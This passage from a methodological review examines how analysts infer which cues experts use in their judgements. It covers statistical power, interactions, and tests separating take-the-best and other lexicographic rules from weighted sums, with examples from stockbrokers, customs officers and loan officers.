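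Real exercises are smaller and noisier. In a textbook example that Beckstead uses, one person judged 30 cases with six cues. One cue had a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146, which gives a $t$ of 1.829. This is below the significance threshold of 2.069, so the usual practice would be to conclude that the person ignored the cue. But if the true weight were exactly 0.267, the cue would reach significance in only 42% of studies this size (the test's power). With 40 cases and the same estimated weight, $t$ would have been 2.19 and the cue would have counted as used. Another cue, with a $t$ of 1.10, would have needed about 85 cases to count as used.

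Beckstead acknowledges that this way of calculating power has critics. It assumes that the true weight equals the estimate, which is in doubt. It also adds no new information, since any cue with the same $t$ in a study of the same size would have the same power. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more simply. The 95% interval for this cue runs from −0.04 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with a person who ignores the cue and with one who gives it twice the estimated weight.

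Low statistical power can make an expert who uses many cues appear to use few. If an expert used six cues, and each had a 42% chance of reaching significance, the count would average about 2.5. Dhami and Mumpower report an average of three cues, which could be too low for the same reason to the extent that it comes from significance tests.

The count also depends on how strict the significance test is. Gillis and colleagues studied 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe the antipsychotic haloperidol based on eight symptoms. According to Beckstead's account of their results, the psychiatrists used an average of 2.4 cues at the 5% significance level, 1.9 at the 1% level and 1.0 at the 0.1% level. All three figures come from the same decisions, but a reader who saw only the last might think the psychiatrists were relying on one cue.

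Two experts could also use the cues in the same proportions but get different counts because one is less consistent. The less consistent expert has to give a cue more weight before it becomes statistically significant. Beckstead calculates that, in a study with 160 cases and 19 cues, if 18 of the cues explain 90% of the variation in an expert's judgements, the last cue has to explain another 0.8% to be significant. If the 18 explain only 50%, it has to explain another 3.9%.

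### The livestock judges

The largest gap between two counts comes from a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, in which seven livestock judges rated written descriptions of pigs and then photographs. They rated 128 descriptions, in which 11 cues varied independently, but only eight photographs, each of them twice. The average number of significant cues was 10.1 with the descriptions and 0.9 with the photographs.

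Phelps and Shanteau thought fewer cues were significant in the photographs than in the descriptions because the characteristics of real pigs are correlated. If a pig's good features tend to come together, a judge who has seen one learns little from the others. They said explicitly that the statistical analysis was not the reason, but Beckstead blames the number of judgements. He calculated effect sizes from the published statistics and found that many cues were more strongly related to the ratings in the photographs than in the descriptions, even though fewer were significant.

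The formula for the standard error supports Beckstead's main point. Suppose a cue had a $t$ of 5 in a regression on 128 judgements and 11 cues. With 16 judgements, its $t$ would be about 0.9, below the significance threshold of 2.8, even if the judge used the cue just as much and the cues were still unrelated. The smaller number of judgements could therefore have produced nearly the whole drop by itself.

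But the effect sizes do not prove that the judges used as many cues with the photographs. Small samples inflate these figures. A yes/no cue with no effect would appear to explain about 7% of the variation in 16 judgements, compared with less than 1% in 128. A cue the judge ignores can also be strongly related to the ratings if it is correlated with one the judge uses. Phelps and Shanteau may be right that correlated cues changed how the judges worked, but eight pigs are too few to show it. A fair test would use the same number of cases in both versions and change only the correlations.

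### Better ways to decide which cues matter

One improvement is to report an interval for every weight and decide beforehand how small a weight would be negligible. The expert uses a cue if the whole interval lies beyond that limit, and the cue's effect is negligible if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. The result might be that an expert uses between three and seven cues, which is more accurate than a single number.

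An interval adds nothing to a significance test if the analyst only checks whether it contains zero. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a 2007 plan for a study of doctors, proposed to count the doctors whose 95% interval for an irrelevant cue excluded zero. This count would show how many doctors demonstrably used the cue, but the remaining doctors might have used it too.

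Thoral and colleagues remark that, in their Amsterdam study of life support, the expected length of stay in intensive care did not appear to influence the doctors significantly. The estimated weight was −0.06, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.45, so a stay of months instead of weeks could lower the odds of continuing life support by 43% or raise them by 57%. The data show that length of stay matters much less than age, but not that doctors disregard it.

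Intervals can also be too narrow. Griffin, Claeys and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing emergency department antibiotic stewardship interventions for skin and soft tissue infections*, asked 113 emergency doctors whether they would prescribe antibiotics in each of eight invented cases. The cues were measures that might discourage unnecessary prescribing, such as an image from a thermal camera. In cases of suspected cellulitis, a skin infection, the camera reduced the probability of a prescription by 17.2 percentage points, with a published interval from 16.7 to 17.7. But the doctors gave only 452 answers about cellulitis, half of them with the camera. A simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of about nine points either way. Comparing answers from the same doctor would reduce that margin, but is unlikely to reduce it to half a point. The published interval probably reflects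 how much the model's predictions varied, and leaves out most of the uncertainty about the effect.

#### Removing a cue and testing the predictions

Another method is to measure how much worse the model predicts without the cue. The analyst uses cross-validation, which tests a model on cases that were not used to fit it. For example, the analyst divides the cases into ten groups, fits the model on nine, predicts the labels in the tenth, and repeats this for each group. The analyst then removes one cue, repeats the procedure and compares the accuracy. Beckstead also considers predicting new judgements the real test of a model.

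A model of Ines's labels would get at least 15 of the 64 wrong without the missed payment, but could get as few as three wrong without the change of accountant. This ranking is more informative than "significant" and "not significant" because it shows how many decisions depend on each cue. It still requires enough data, however. In an exercise with 50 firms, the change of accountant would affect only two or three labels, and an ordinary expert's inconsistency could easily hide that.

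Correlated cues can mislead the analyst here too. If losses and debts nearly always occur together, the model can still predict well after only one is removed, whichever it is, and the analyst may conclude that neither matters. Removing both at once would show that at least one matters.

*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a 2016 study of nurses, shows that a model of people's judgements can stop improving even when they use more cues than it needs. The researchers added vital signs one at a time to a model of the nurses' judgements of whether patients were at risk. They scored the model by the chance that it ranked a case the nurses judged to be at risk above one they judged not to be, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Heart rate alone gave 0.82, adding breathing rate raised this to 0.88, and adding consciousness raised it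 to 0.90. Temperature and blood pressure brought no visible improvement, but the median nurse gave about 20% of the total weight to cues outside the three most important. The model combined all the nurses, so it would also have missed a cue that only a few of them used.

A similar problem affects comparisons between one-cue models and weighted sums. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tested several models of how survey participants, who were apparently not experts, choose between profiles. In the general task, a model that used only political party predicted 63% of new participants' choices, a tree that used the cues in order predicted 70%, and a weighted sum predicted 73%. The other cues therefore carried information that party did not. But each model applied one rule to everybody, so a weighted sum could predict best even if each participant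 used a single cue, as long as the cue differed between participants. To find out whether an individual uses one cue, the analyst has to fit and test the models on that individual's choices.

#### Letting the software choose the cues

Sparse regression builds the selection of cues into the fitting. Ordinary regression makes the squared errors as small as possible, while the most common sparse method, the lasso, minimises

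$$\sum (Y-\hat{Y})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k} |b_i|$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction, and the second term is a penalty on the size of the weights. Before fitting, the analyst puts the cues on a common scale so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. As $\lambda$ increases, more weights become exactly zero. The analyst usually picks the value of $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions in cross-validation. The cues with nonzero weights then make a convenient short list.

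The list of selected cues can change a great deal with small changes in the data. If two cues are highly correlated, the lasso will often keep one and drop the other, and changing a few cases may reverse the choice. Other methods that select cues have the same problem. Schilling, Mortimer and colleagues used decision trees to model which of 1,903 Australian patients received cholesterol-lowering drugs from their doctors (*Using Classification and Regression Trees (CART) to Identify Prescribing Thresholds*). They then drew 100 new samples from the same data and grew a tree from each. LDL cholesterol and diabetes appeared in all 100 trees. Total cholesterol was the third question in the main tree but in only six of the 100, while the patient's education was third in 44. Total cholesterol includes LDL, so it added less information once the tree had used LDL.

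If a selection can be this unstable with 1,903 cases, an analyst with 50 shouldn't trust a single short list. Repeating the selection on many resamples, as Schilling and colleagues did, shows how often the software keeps each cue. A cue it keeps in 95 of 100 samples deserves more confidence than one it keeps in 40, though it may often drop a cue the expert relies on if that cue has a close substitute.

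### Using what other experts do

Experts rarely have time to label hundreds of cases, but the analyst can often get several experts to label a moderate number each. A multilevel model, also known as a hierarchical model, uses all their labels together while allowing their weights to differ:

$$b_{ij} = \mu_j + u_{ij}$$

The weight that expert $i$ gives to cue $j$ is the average weight for that cue, $\mu_j$, plus the expert's own deviation, $u_{ij}$. The model estimates how much these deviations vary and adjusts each expert's weights towards the average. The adjustment is larger for experts whose labels provide less information about their weights.

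The cue with a weight of 0.267 has a standard error of 0.146. If other experts' weights for this cue average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the pooled estimate for this expert is 0.15, based about one third on the expert's own figure and two thirds on the average. The pooled estimate is usually more accurate than the separate one, but it makes an unusual expert look more typical. With only eight cases per doctor, as in the study by Griffin and colleagues, each doctor's estimated weights would depend mostly on the other doctors' judgments.

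Many pooled models don't estimate individual weights. Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues (2025), in *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, asked 593 Swedish primary care doctors how likely they were to provide a practice that guidelines advise against. Each doctor rated six scenarios. The model let doctors differ in their overall willingness but gave each cue a single weight across all doctors. A request from the patient raised the average rating by 14 points out of 100, but the model can't show whether some doctors ignored such requests while others readily gave in.

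The Amsterdam model also has a single set of weights. Fitting a separate model for each doctor was hardly possible, because it would have meant estimating 26 numbers from 25 cases. Thoral and colleagues also fitted separate models for groups of doctors. They found that frailty on admission counted for much more among doctors training in intensive care than among fully qualified specialists, so the weights for the whole group describe neither group well.

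A cue can seem to have no effect on a group because people use it in opposite ways. In *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (Schulz, Bröder and colleagues, 2026), people chose which words to study again before a memory test. In the second of two experiments, the words varied in font and in how common they were. Only one of these cues affected the choices of the group as a whole, although most individuals used both, with some preferring the words that others avoided. These people were not experts, but if experts had different theories of the same cue, its effects could cancel out in the same way. A pooled model therefore has to include the deviations $u_{ij}$ before we can conclude from it that a cue went unused.

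### Interactions between cues

The models so far add up separate contributions from each cue. Experts often say that this isn't how they think, and that what one piece of information means depends on the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and add it to the model as a product:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + b_{12}X_1X_2 + e$$

If $b_{12}$ is not zero, the effect of the first cue depends on the value of the second.

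Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers to look for such effects. Broker A named 11 cues as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on, including a company's short-term prospects, its price relative to its earnings and the trend in trading volume. Slovic gave each cue two values, such as "up" and "down", and made up 128 companies using a balanced sixteenth of the 2,048 possible combinations. Both brokers rated how strongly they would recommend each stock on a nine-point scale, which took them nine or ten hours over three weeks.

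Six of the 11 cues had a significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings, and seven did on Broker B's. Six interactions between cues were also significant for Broker A and five for Broker B. One interaction was between trading volume and the support trend, which is the direction of a share's recent low points. Broker A considered rising volume a good sign when the support trend was rising and a bad sign when it was falling. He explained that heavy trading in a falling share means everyone is selling, while light trading means people are confident enough to hold on.

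The two effects nearly cancelled when averaged over all 128 companies, so volume changed Broker A's ratings by only 0.14 points. An analyst using an additive model would have concluded that he ignored volume. For both brokers, every cue that had no significant effect of its own, except the number of shares outstanding, took part in a significant interaction. Counting interactions raises the number of cues each broker used from six or seven to ten of the 11.

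The importance of the interactions depends on the measure. The cues' separate effects explained 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and the interactions 7%. For Broker B, the figures were 80% and 5%. Slovic thought these percentages understated the interactions because variance depends on the square of an effect. For example, short-term prospects changed Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points, and his largest interaction had an effect of 0.48. The interaction was more than a fifth as large but explained only a twentieth as much variance. When Slovic added up the sizes of the significant effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B.

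The higher figures should be treated with some caution because Slovic had many interactions to test. Eleven cues form 55 pairs, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the brokers only added up the cues. Five of Broker A's six interactions were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so some of them may well be accidental. The evidence for Broker B is stronger, since three of his five were significant at the 1% level. Two interactions, including the one between volume and the support trend, also appeared in almost identical form in both brokers' ratings. It is therefore fairly safe to say that both brokers used some cues in combination, but not that each used exactly ten.

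### Why adding up the cues still predicts well

Most interactions change the strength of a cue's effect without reversing it, and a weighted sum can capture much of that change. Suppose an officer labels a firm risky only if it has both made a loss and owes more than it owns. This is a strong interaction, because neither sign matters without the other. If the two signs are unrelated, a weighted sum still explains 67% of the variance in the labels, because each sign makes the "risky" label more likely on average. If the signs agree in 90% of firms, it explains 91%, because the interaction then makes a difference in few firms. With a suitable threshold, the sum would also reproduce every label.

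In the Swedish study, a patient's request raised the doctors' rating by 29 points when an inadvisable practice took little time, but made no difference when it was time-consuming. This interaction matters to anyone who wants to reduce such care. Yet when Roczniewska and colleagues added 11 interaction terms to their model, the share of variance that the cues explained only rose from 22% to 28%.

The exact weights also have fairly little effect on predictions. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, point out that even sums with equal or random weights often predict outcomes better than people do. A model can therefore predict an expert's labels well even if its weights are wrong and it lacks the right interactions.

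In a balanced design with yes/no cues, estimating an interaction (how much one cue changes another's effect) takes four times as many cases as estimating the effect itself with the same precision. Griffin and colleagues left interactions out of their model because their sample was too small. An analyst with 50 cases can't search 55 pairs of cues for interactions, but can ask the expert beforehand which cues change each other's meaning and include enough cases to test two or three of those claims.

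A few product terms may not reveal that the number of cues a person looks at depends on the case. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, repeat an old criticism of the linear model, that it assumes a person applies the same weights every time. This isn't true of Ruth, the loan officer who stops at the first cue that settles the matter. Although a weighted sum of three cues reproduces her labels, she looks at only one cue for 32 of the 64 possible firms, two for 16 and three for the other 16, an average of 1.75. The weights show which cues can affect her labels, but not how many she looks at before deciding about any one firm.

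## Testing whether an expert follows a lexicographic rule

An analyst needs more than an expert's cue weights to tell whether the expert stops at the first cue that decides a case. The usual test is to work out how a lexicographic rule and its rivals would classify every case, then see which rule's answers are closest to the expert's. But a weighted sum with the right weights can imitate any lexicographic rule, so the result depends on which cases the expert sees and which weights the analyst gives the sum.

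### How the rules work

Take-the-best works on pairs, so suppose the invented bank asks its officers which of two firms is more likely to default. An officer using take-the-best would do this:

1. Rank the warning signs by how well they predict default.
2. Check the top sign for both firms.
3. If only one firm has it, choose that firm and stop.
4. If both firms have it, or neither does, move to the next sign and repeat step 3.
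5. If the firms match on every sign, guess.

A fast-and-frugal tree classifies one case at a time. Each question has one answer that ends the classification (an exit) and one that leads to the next question, except the last question, where both answers are exits. Ruth's rule is such a tree, with three questions and four exits. Another officer could ask about the same signs but use different exits, for instance by calling a firm safe at once if it has never missed a payment. The matching heuristic, in which the expert checks a few cues for a warning value, might also describe how an expert classifies a single case.

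An analyst can also search for the tree by computer. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) describes a method that builds trees one question at a time. Each step creates two candidates, one that continues if the case meets the criterion and one that continues if it doesn't, and at the end the method keeps the tree with the best score. The paper uses these trees to decide who should get a treatment, but an analyst could use the same search to find the tree that matches an expert's labels most often.

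### Why labels often fit both kinds of rule

Suppose only firm A has the first warning sign, and only firm B has the second and third. Take-the-best picks A as the riskier firm. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 picks B, by five points to four. But with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, it also picks A, by eight points to six.

| Only A has | Only B has | Take-the-best | Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | Counting signs |
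|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2nd | A | A (8 to 4) | A (4 to 3) | tie |
| 1st | 2nd, 3rd | A | A (8 to 6) | B (5 to 4) | B |
| 1st | 2nd, 3rd, 4th | A | A (8 to 7) | B (6 to 4) | B |
| 1st, 4th | 2nd, 3rd | A | A (9 to 6) | tie (5 to 5) | tie |

With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each sign outweighs all the later ones together, so the sum gives the same answer as take-the-best for every possible pair. No set of choices could show whether an officer adds up these weights or stops at the first difference.

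Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, concludes that a study relying on choices alone gives only an upper limit on how many people use take-the-best, because some of those it counts may be using a weighted sum with steep weights. Choices can still show that someone is not using take-the-best with a particular ranking of the signs, as when an officer regularly picks B in the second row.

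Fast-and-frugal trees have the same problem, since a weighted sum of yes/no cues with a threshold can reproduce any of them, including Ruth's. The labels also may not reveal which tree an expert uses. With six warning signs, there are 480 trees with three questions, but they produce only 160 different sets of labels. Ruth asks about losses before debts, but her labels would be the same if she asked in the opposite order. If an officer calls a firm risky as soon as any of three signs is present, six different trees fit equally well.

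### Choosing cases that separate the rules

Two different rules may rarely give opposite answers. Four yes/no signs allow 40 kinds of pair, ignoring which firm comes first and whether matching signs are both present or both absent. Take-the-best and a sum with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give opposite answers for only two of the 40 (the second and third rows of the table). They agree on 35, and the sum produces a tie for the other three. If the bank picked two different profiles at random from the 16 possible ones, the rules would give opposite answers 2.5% of the time, so an officer who judged 40 random pairs would see about one such pair.

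Single cases are a slightly better test. Ines's and Ruth's rules look very different, but they would give the same label to 55 of the 64 possible firms. Only the other nine firms can show which of the two rules an officer uses.

In *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011) use the priority heuristic, a lexicographic rule for choosing between gambles, as a warning about how test cases are selected. The heuristic did well in the study that introduced it, but it made the same prediction as an established rival for 89% of the choices in that study. Its performance dropped sharply when other researchers used more choices for which the two made different predictions.

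Jekel and colleagues propose a standard way to choose cases. The analyst works out what each rule predicts for every possible case and measures how far apart the predictions of any two rules are. The analyst then selects the cases with the largest average distance, provided that any two rules differ clearly on at least one of them. In simulations, this method identified the rule behind the answers more often than drawing cases at random, with every kind of pair equally likely. Cases from real files would usually work less well than these random draws, because warning signs that tend to occur together seldom point in opposite directions.

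Jekel and colleagues point out that people may abandon a rule they use at work if it works badly on the cases chosen for the exercise. A set made up entirely of conflicts carries this risk, which is another reason to mix diagnostic cases with ordinary ones.

The diagnostic cases also differ from expert to expert. An officer who ranks debts above missed payments should be tested with different pairs from one who ranks missed payments above debts. The analyst can infer each expert's likely ranking from a first round of answers or importance ratings, then construct pairs to suit that expert.

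### Comparing rules by their likelihood

No expert follows a rule perfectly, so the analyst needs a way to compare imperfect fits. Counting how many answers fit each rule seems natural, but it gives misleading results when a rule predicts a guess for some cases. In 2003 Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer proposed a method that many later studies have used. Each rule predicts an answer for every case, and the expert is assumed to depart from the rule by accident with the same probability, $\varepsilon$, every time. If $k$ of $n$ answers fit the rule, their likelihood is

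$$L = (1-\varepsilon)^{k}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-k}$$

The best estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers that don't fit the rule, $(n-k)/n$. Where a rule predicts a guess, each answer has probability 0.5 instead.

Suppose an officer judges 40 pairs for which take-the-best and a particular weighted sum give opposite answers, and 31 of the answers fit take-the-best. The estimated error rate is 9/40, or 0.225, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

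$$31\ln 0.775 + 9\ln 0.225 \approx -21.3$$

The log-likelihood for someone who guesses every time is $40\ln 0.5$, or about −27.7. The answers are therefore about 600 times as likely under take-the-best as under guessing.

Take-the-best has an advantage, because its error rate was adjusted to fit the data and guessing has nothing to adjust. Researchers often correct for this with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

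$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + q\ln n$$

Here $q$ is the number of adjustable quantities, and a lower value is better.

| Rule | Answers that fit | Error rate | $\ln L$ | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 31 of 40 | 0.225 | −21.3 | 46.3 |
| Guessing | | 0.5 (fixed) | −27.7 | 55.5 |
| Weighted sum | 9 of 40 | 0.5 (upper limit) | −27.7 | 59.1 |

The error rate must have an upper limit. Without one, the weighted sum could have an error rate of 0.775 and fit exactly as well as take-the-best, because a rule that is wrong 31 times out of 40 predicts the answers well if its predictions are reversed.

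Take-the-best clearly fits best here, but an error rate of 22.5% is high. Glöckner reports that in simulations by Bröder and Schiffer, the method separated rules well up to an error rate of about 25%. Repeated cases provide a further check. If the nine misfits were random slips, the officer should give the same answer to a repeated pair about 65% of the time ($0.775^2 + 0.225^2$). If the officer instead gives the same answer 95% of the time, most of the misfits are consistent choices that take-the-best doesn't predict, rather than slips.

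#### Penalising flexibility properly

BIC penalises rules for their number of adjustable parameters, but two rules with the same number can differ greatly in how many patterns of answers they can fit. *A shift in strategy or “error”?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) compares a version of a rule that allows error rates of up to 3% with one that allows up to 20%. Each has one adjustable error rate, so BIC penalises them equally, although the second can fit many more patterns.

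They use normalised maximum likelihood instead. This divides the likelihood of the actual answers by the sum of the best likelihoods the model could have achieved for every possible set of answers. The calculation is easy for four answers:

| Model | Sum over all possible results | Score if all four fit | Score if three fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with errors up to 3% | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rule with errors up to 20% | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
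| Guessing | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

If all four of a person's answers fit the rule, the strict version of the rule scores highest. If one answer doesn't fit, the looser version scores highest, but guessing scores almost as well, so the answers are almost no evidence that the person is following the rule.

### Errors that vary from case to case

The assumption of a constant error rate suits someone whose finger occasionally slips. It doesn't suit someone who finds some comparisons harder than others. Suppose an officer weighs the four signs as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and judges 20 pairs of each of three kinds:

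| Only A has | Only B has | Points | Choices that fit the officer's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2nd | 3rd | 7 to 2 | 20 of 20 |
| 1st | 2nd | 4 to 3 | 13 of 20 |
| 1st | 2nd, 3rd | 4 to 5 | 13 of 20 |

The officer never makes a mistake when the difference is large but often does when it is one point, as one would expect of someone who weighs the cues intuitively. A single error rate of 23% fits this pattern poorly, with a log-likelihood of −32.6, compared with −25.9 if each kind of pair has its own rate. A standard test rejects the constant rate ($p \approx 0.001$). An analyst who allowed only a constant rate would have to leave this officer unclassified.

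In 2014 Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen proposed solving this problem by letting the error rate vary between kinds of pair, provided that errors are never more common when the difference in weighted sums is larger and no error rate exceeds 50%. They tested this on 79 people who each made 96 choices between two fictitious products, based on approval or disapproval from four reviewers of known reliability. With constant error rates, more than a third of the participants fitted none of the rules acceptably. When the error rates for the weighted sum could vary, only three participants remained unclassified, and 87% were best described by a weighted sum with either constant or varying error rates.

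The older method may therefore leave out mostly people who weigh cues. If so, a study that drops them and reports percentages of the rest will overstate how common lexicographic rules are. The correction can also apply to take-the-best, because a person who must check three cues before finding a difference has more chances to make a mistake than one who stops at the first.

Researchers can tell that people use a weighted sum more easily than they can tell which version people use. Heck (2017) classified 104 people by two criteria. Both assigned 78% to a weighted sum and 9% to take-the-best, but one criterion selected the version with constant errors for most of the weighted-sum group, while the other selected the version with varying errors.

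### People who mix rules

The officer with 31 answers that fit take-the-best may have used that rule for most firms and weighed the signs for the rest, in which case the other answers would not be errors. Davis-Stober and Brown model this as a mixture, in which a person picks a rule at random for each case and then applies it without error. They compare it with a model in which the person always uses the same rule but sometimes makes errors. When they reanalysed data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study of preferences, the single-rule model best described some people and the mixture best described others.

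Ordinary pairs, on which the rules agree, can help distinguish the two explanations. If the officer uses a single rule and slips 22.5% of the time, he or she should also get about nine of 40 ordinary pairs wrong. If the officer switches between two rules without slipping, he or she should get all 40 right, because both rules give the same answer. An exercise with only diagnostic pairs, on which the rules disagree, would not distinguish the explanations.

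Such a mixture treats switching as random, but experts may change rules for a reason, such as tiredness or an unusually difficult file. Hough, Gluck and Lee, in *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, extend models that use several measures of behaviour to infer when a person changes rules. The models were developed for choices between options, and extending them to category learning brings them closer to experts' task of classifying cases.

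### Response times and confidence

Two rules that predict the same answers may still predict different response times. Glöckner compares take-the-best with a weighted sum that people calculate step by step, and with an intuitive process that takes in all the cues at once and settles on the option with the more coherent support. All three strategies predict that the person will choose A in each kind of pair below.

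| Pair | Take-the-best | Calculated sum | Intuitive process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues 1, 2 and 3 favour A, cue 4 favours B | quick | same time for all | quickest |
| Cues 1 and 3 favour A, cues 2 and 4 favour B | quick | same time for all | slower |
| Cues 1 and 2 match, cue 3 favours A, cue 4 favours B | slow | same time for all | slower |

Response times and confidence can help show whether an expert uses take-the-best. Someone using take-the-best needs longer only when the top cue isn't enough to classify the case, while the intuitive process takes longer when the cues conflict. Someone using take-the-best should also feel more confident when the classification is based on a more valid cue, while someone using a weighted sum should feel more confident when the sums are further apart.

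Glöckner's method combines these measures. It assumes that the logarithms of the response times follow a normal distribution, with a mean for each kind of pair of

$$\mu_i = \mu + t_iR$$

The rule determines $t_i$, the relative time for pair $i$, and the analyst estimates the average, $\mu$, and the size of the effect, $R$. The analyst models confidence ratings in the same way. Multiplying the likelihoods of the answers, times and ratings gives a combined likelihood for each rule, which BIC then adjusts for the number of estimated quantities. *Implementation of the Multiple-Measure Maximum Likelihood strategy classification method in R* (Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner, 2010) provides software and a practical guide.

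In the simulations by Jekel and colleagues, adding response times and confidence made it easier to identify the rule, especially when the cases weren't very diagnostic. But the simulated people behaved exactly as one of the rules predicted, apart from random noise. A real loan officer may read the whole sheet out of habit before basing the decision on one line, and the response time would then mostly reflect reading.

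Another option is to record which information people look up. Older studies hid each cue behind a card or a box on a screen, so that people had to uncover the cues one at a time. Glöckner objects that this prevents quick comparisons and discourages intuitive judgement, so the method may produce the step-by-step search it is meant to detect. Eye-tracking interferes less, but a person who looks at every cue may still base the decision on only one.

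### Burglars, police officers and customs officers

The best-known evidence that experts use take-the-best comes from two studies comparing experts with novices. In 2009 Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked burglars, police officers and students which of two homes was more likely to be burgled. Take-the-best was the rule that most often described how the burglars and police officers chose, and it described the students' choices less often.

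In 2013 Thorsten Pachur and Gianmarco Marinello asked airport customs officers and novices which passengers they would search for drugs. According to Decision Science News' *Heuristics for dodging Swiss customs*, they got their eight cues from an interview with a chief customs officer: flight origin, nationality, gender, age, amount of luggage, clothing, walking speed and eye contact. Take-the-best described most of the officers, and a rule that combines cues described most of the novices.

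This difference between experts and novices is more convincing because it appeared in both studies, which covered different professions. Its meaning is less clear because both studies relied on participants' own ratings of the cues and on a short list of candidate rules.

#### What the self-reported weights could have done

The researchers used each person's own ratings of the cues to predict what that person would choose under each rule. In the customs study, participants rated how informative each cue was on a scale from 1 to 100. Take-the-best uses only the order of these ratings, but the weighted sum also uses their sizes.

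Suppose an officer really gives three cues weights of 8, 4 and 3, but rates them 80, 60 and 50. When one passenger has the first cue and another has the second and third, the officer adds up the weights and picks the first passenger, by 8 to 7. Take-the-best also picks the first passenger, but a weighted sum based on the ratings picks the second, by 110 to 80. With enough pairs like this, the analyst would classify the officer as using take-the-best, although the officer weighs all three cues every time.

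Errors in the ratings can also bias the test against take-the-best. If an officer rates flight origin slightly above nationality but checks nationality first, take-the-best will make the wrong prediction whenever the two conflict. A weighted sum that gives those cues nearly equal weights may still predict correctly, because the other cues often determine the result.

The first kind of error could explain the results only if experts understate the differences between cues more than novices do. The customs officers' ratings were more spread out than the novices', which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the officers' real weights could have differed even more than their ratings.

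Pachur and Marinello found that the greater spread partly accounted for the officers' greater use of take-the-best. If one cue seems much more informative than the others, it makes sense to rely on it. But the spread also makes the test harder, because a weighted sum with very unequal weights gives nearly the same answers as take-the-best. Choices therefore provide the least evidence of a lexicographic rule for the officers with the clearest reason to use one.

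Even when the researchers supply the validities, whether an answer distinguishes take-the-best from a weighted sum can depend on how the analyst scales the weights. Suppose four cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first favours one option while the third and fourth favour the other. If the analyst uses the validities as weights, the second option wins by 1.3 to 0.9, whereas take-the-best picks the first. But a cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so Glöckner subtracts 0.5 from each validity. The first option then wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the two rules predict the same answer.

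#### What the short list could have done

Decision Science News lists four candidate strategies for the customs study: a weighted sum, a sum with equal weights, take-the-best and guessing. An expert who uses some other rule will be classified under the closest of these. For example, an officer who considers only flight origin and nationality and weighs them against each other would usually be classified as using take-the-best.

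Hilbig and Moshagen simulated 1,000 sets of answers from someone who ignores the best cue and counts the others. When that rule wasn't among the candidates, the analysis misclassified every set, 93% as ordinary counting and the rest as guessing. They then added a baseline model that sets no conditions on the error rates and carries a heavy penalty for its flexibility. With this model included, the analysis left 99.9% of the sets unclassified, which is the right result when the true rule is missing.

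The safest conclusion about burglars and customs officers is that their top cues dominated their choices more than the novices' did. The claim that they stopped at the first cue that differed between cases would need support from response times, eye movements or pairs of cases designed for each individual.

#### Loan officers

Other experts have given different results. In a preliminary paper, *Loan officers' decision strategies*, Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues (2020) asked 42 loan officers at a Dutch bank to choose the more creditworthy company in each of 30 pairs. A weighted sum best described the choices of 62% of the officers, a sum with equal weights 21%, and take-the-best 14%. Two rules fitted one officer's choices equally well.

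The researchers also tracked the officers' eye movements. Officers using take-the-best with a senior colleague's ranking of the cues would have needed to check between one and three cues per pair. But where the officers looked depended more on a cue's position on the screen than on its importance. This fits the classification, although it mostly shows how they read the screen.

The difference from the customs officers could be due to the profession, the materials or the analysis, and one study of each group isn't enough to tell which. Boksem and colleagues mention a 1985 study in which loan officers ignored more information when there was more to process, and weighed cues against one another more when the companies were similar. So whether an officer appears to use a lexicographic or a compensatory rule may depend on the exercise.

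The way the exercise presents its cues may be part of the explanation. Many researchers have assumed that people rarely use rules that ignore information when all of it is in front of them, because they can take it in at a glance. Pachur (2022) reviewed studies that presented information this way and found that results varied widely. Some showed that such rules were common.

### Searching for rules automatically

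Language models can now generate rules that researchers didn't think of, which addresses the problem of testing only a short list of rules. The work so far has used members of the public rather than experts, and much of it reanalyses Hilbig and Moshagen's data on choices between products.

*Centaur* (2024) describes a language model, also called Centaur, trained to predict people's answers in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers gave another language model, DeepSeek-R1, some of the participants' choices between reviewed products and asked it to explain them. It suggested that a participant chose the product with more approvals and used the most reliable reviewer to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than take-the-best, counting or a weighted sum based on the reviewers' validities. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't.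 In these, people had preferred a product with fewer approvals because a more reliable reviewer liked it. A weighted average of counting and take-the-best accounted for these choices and fitted about as well as Centaur.

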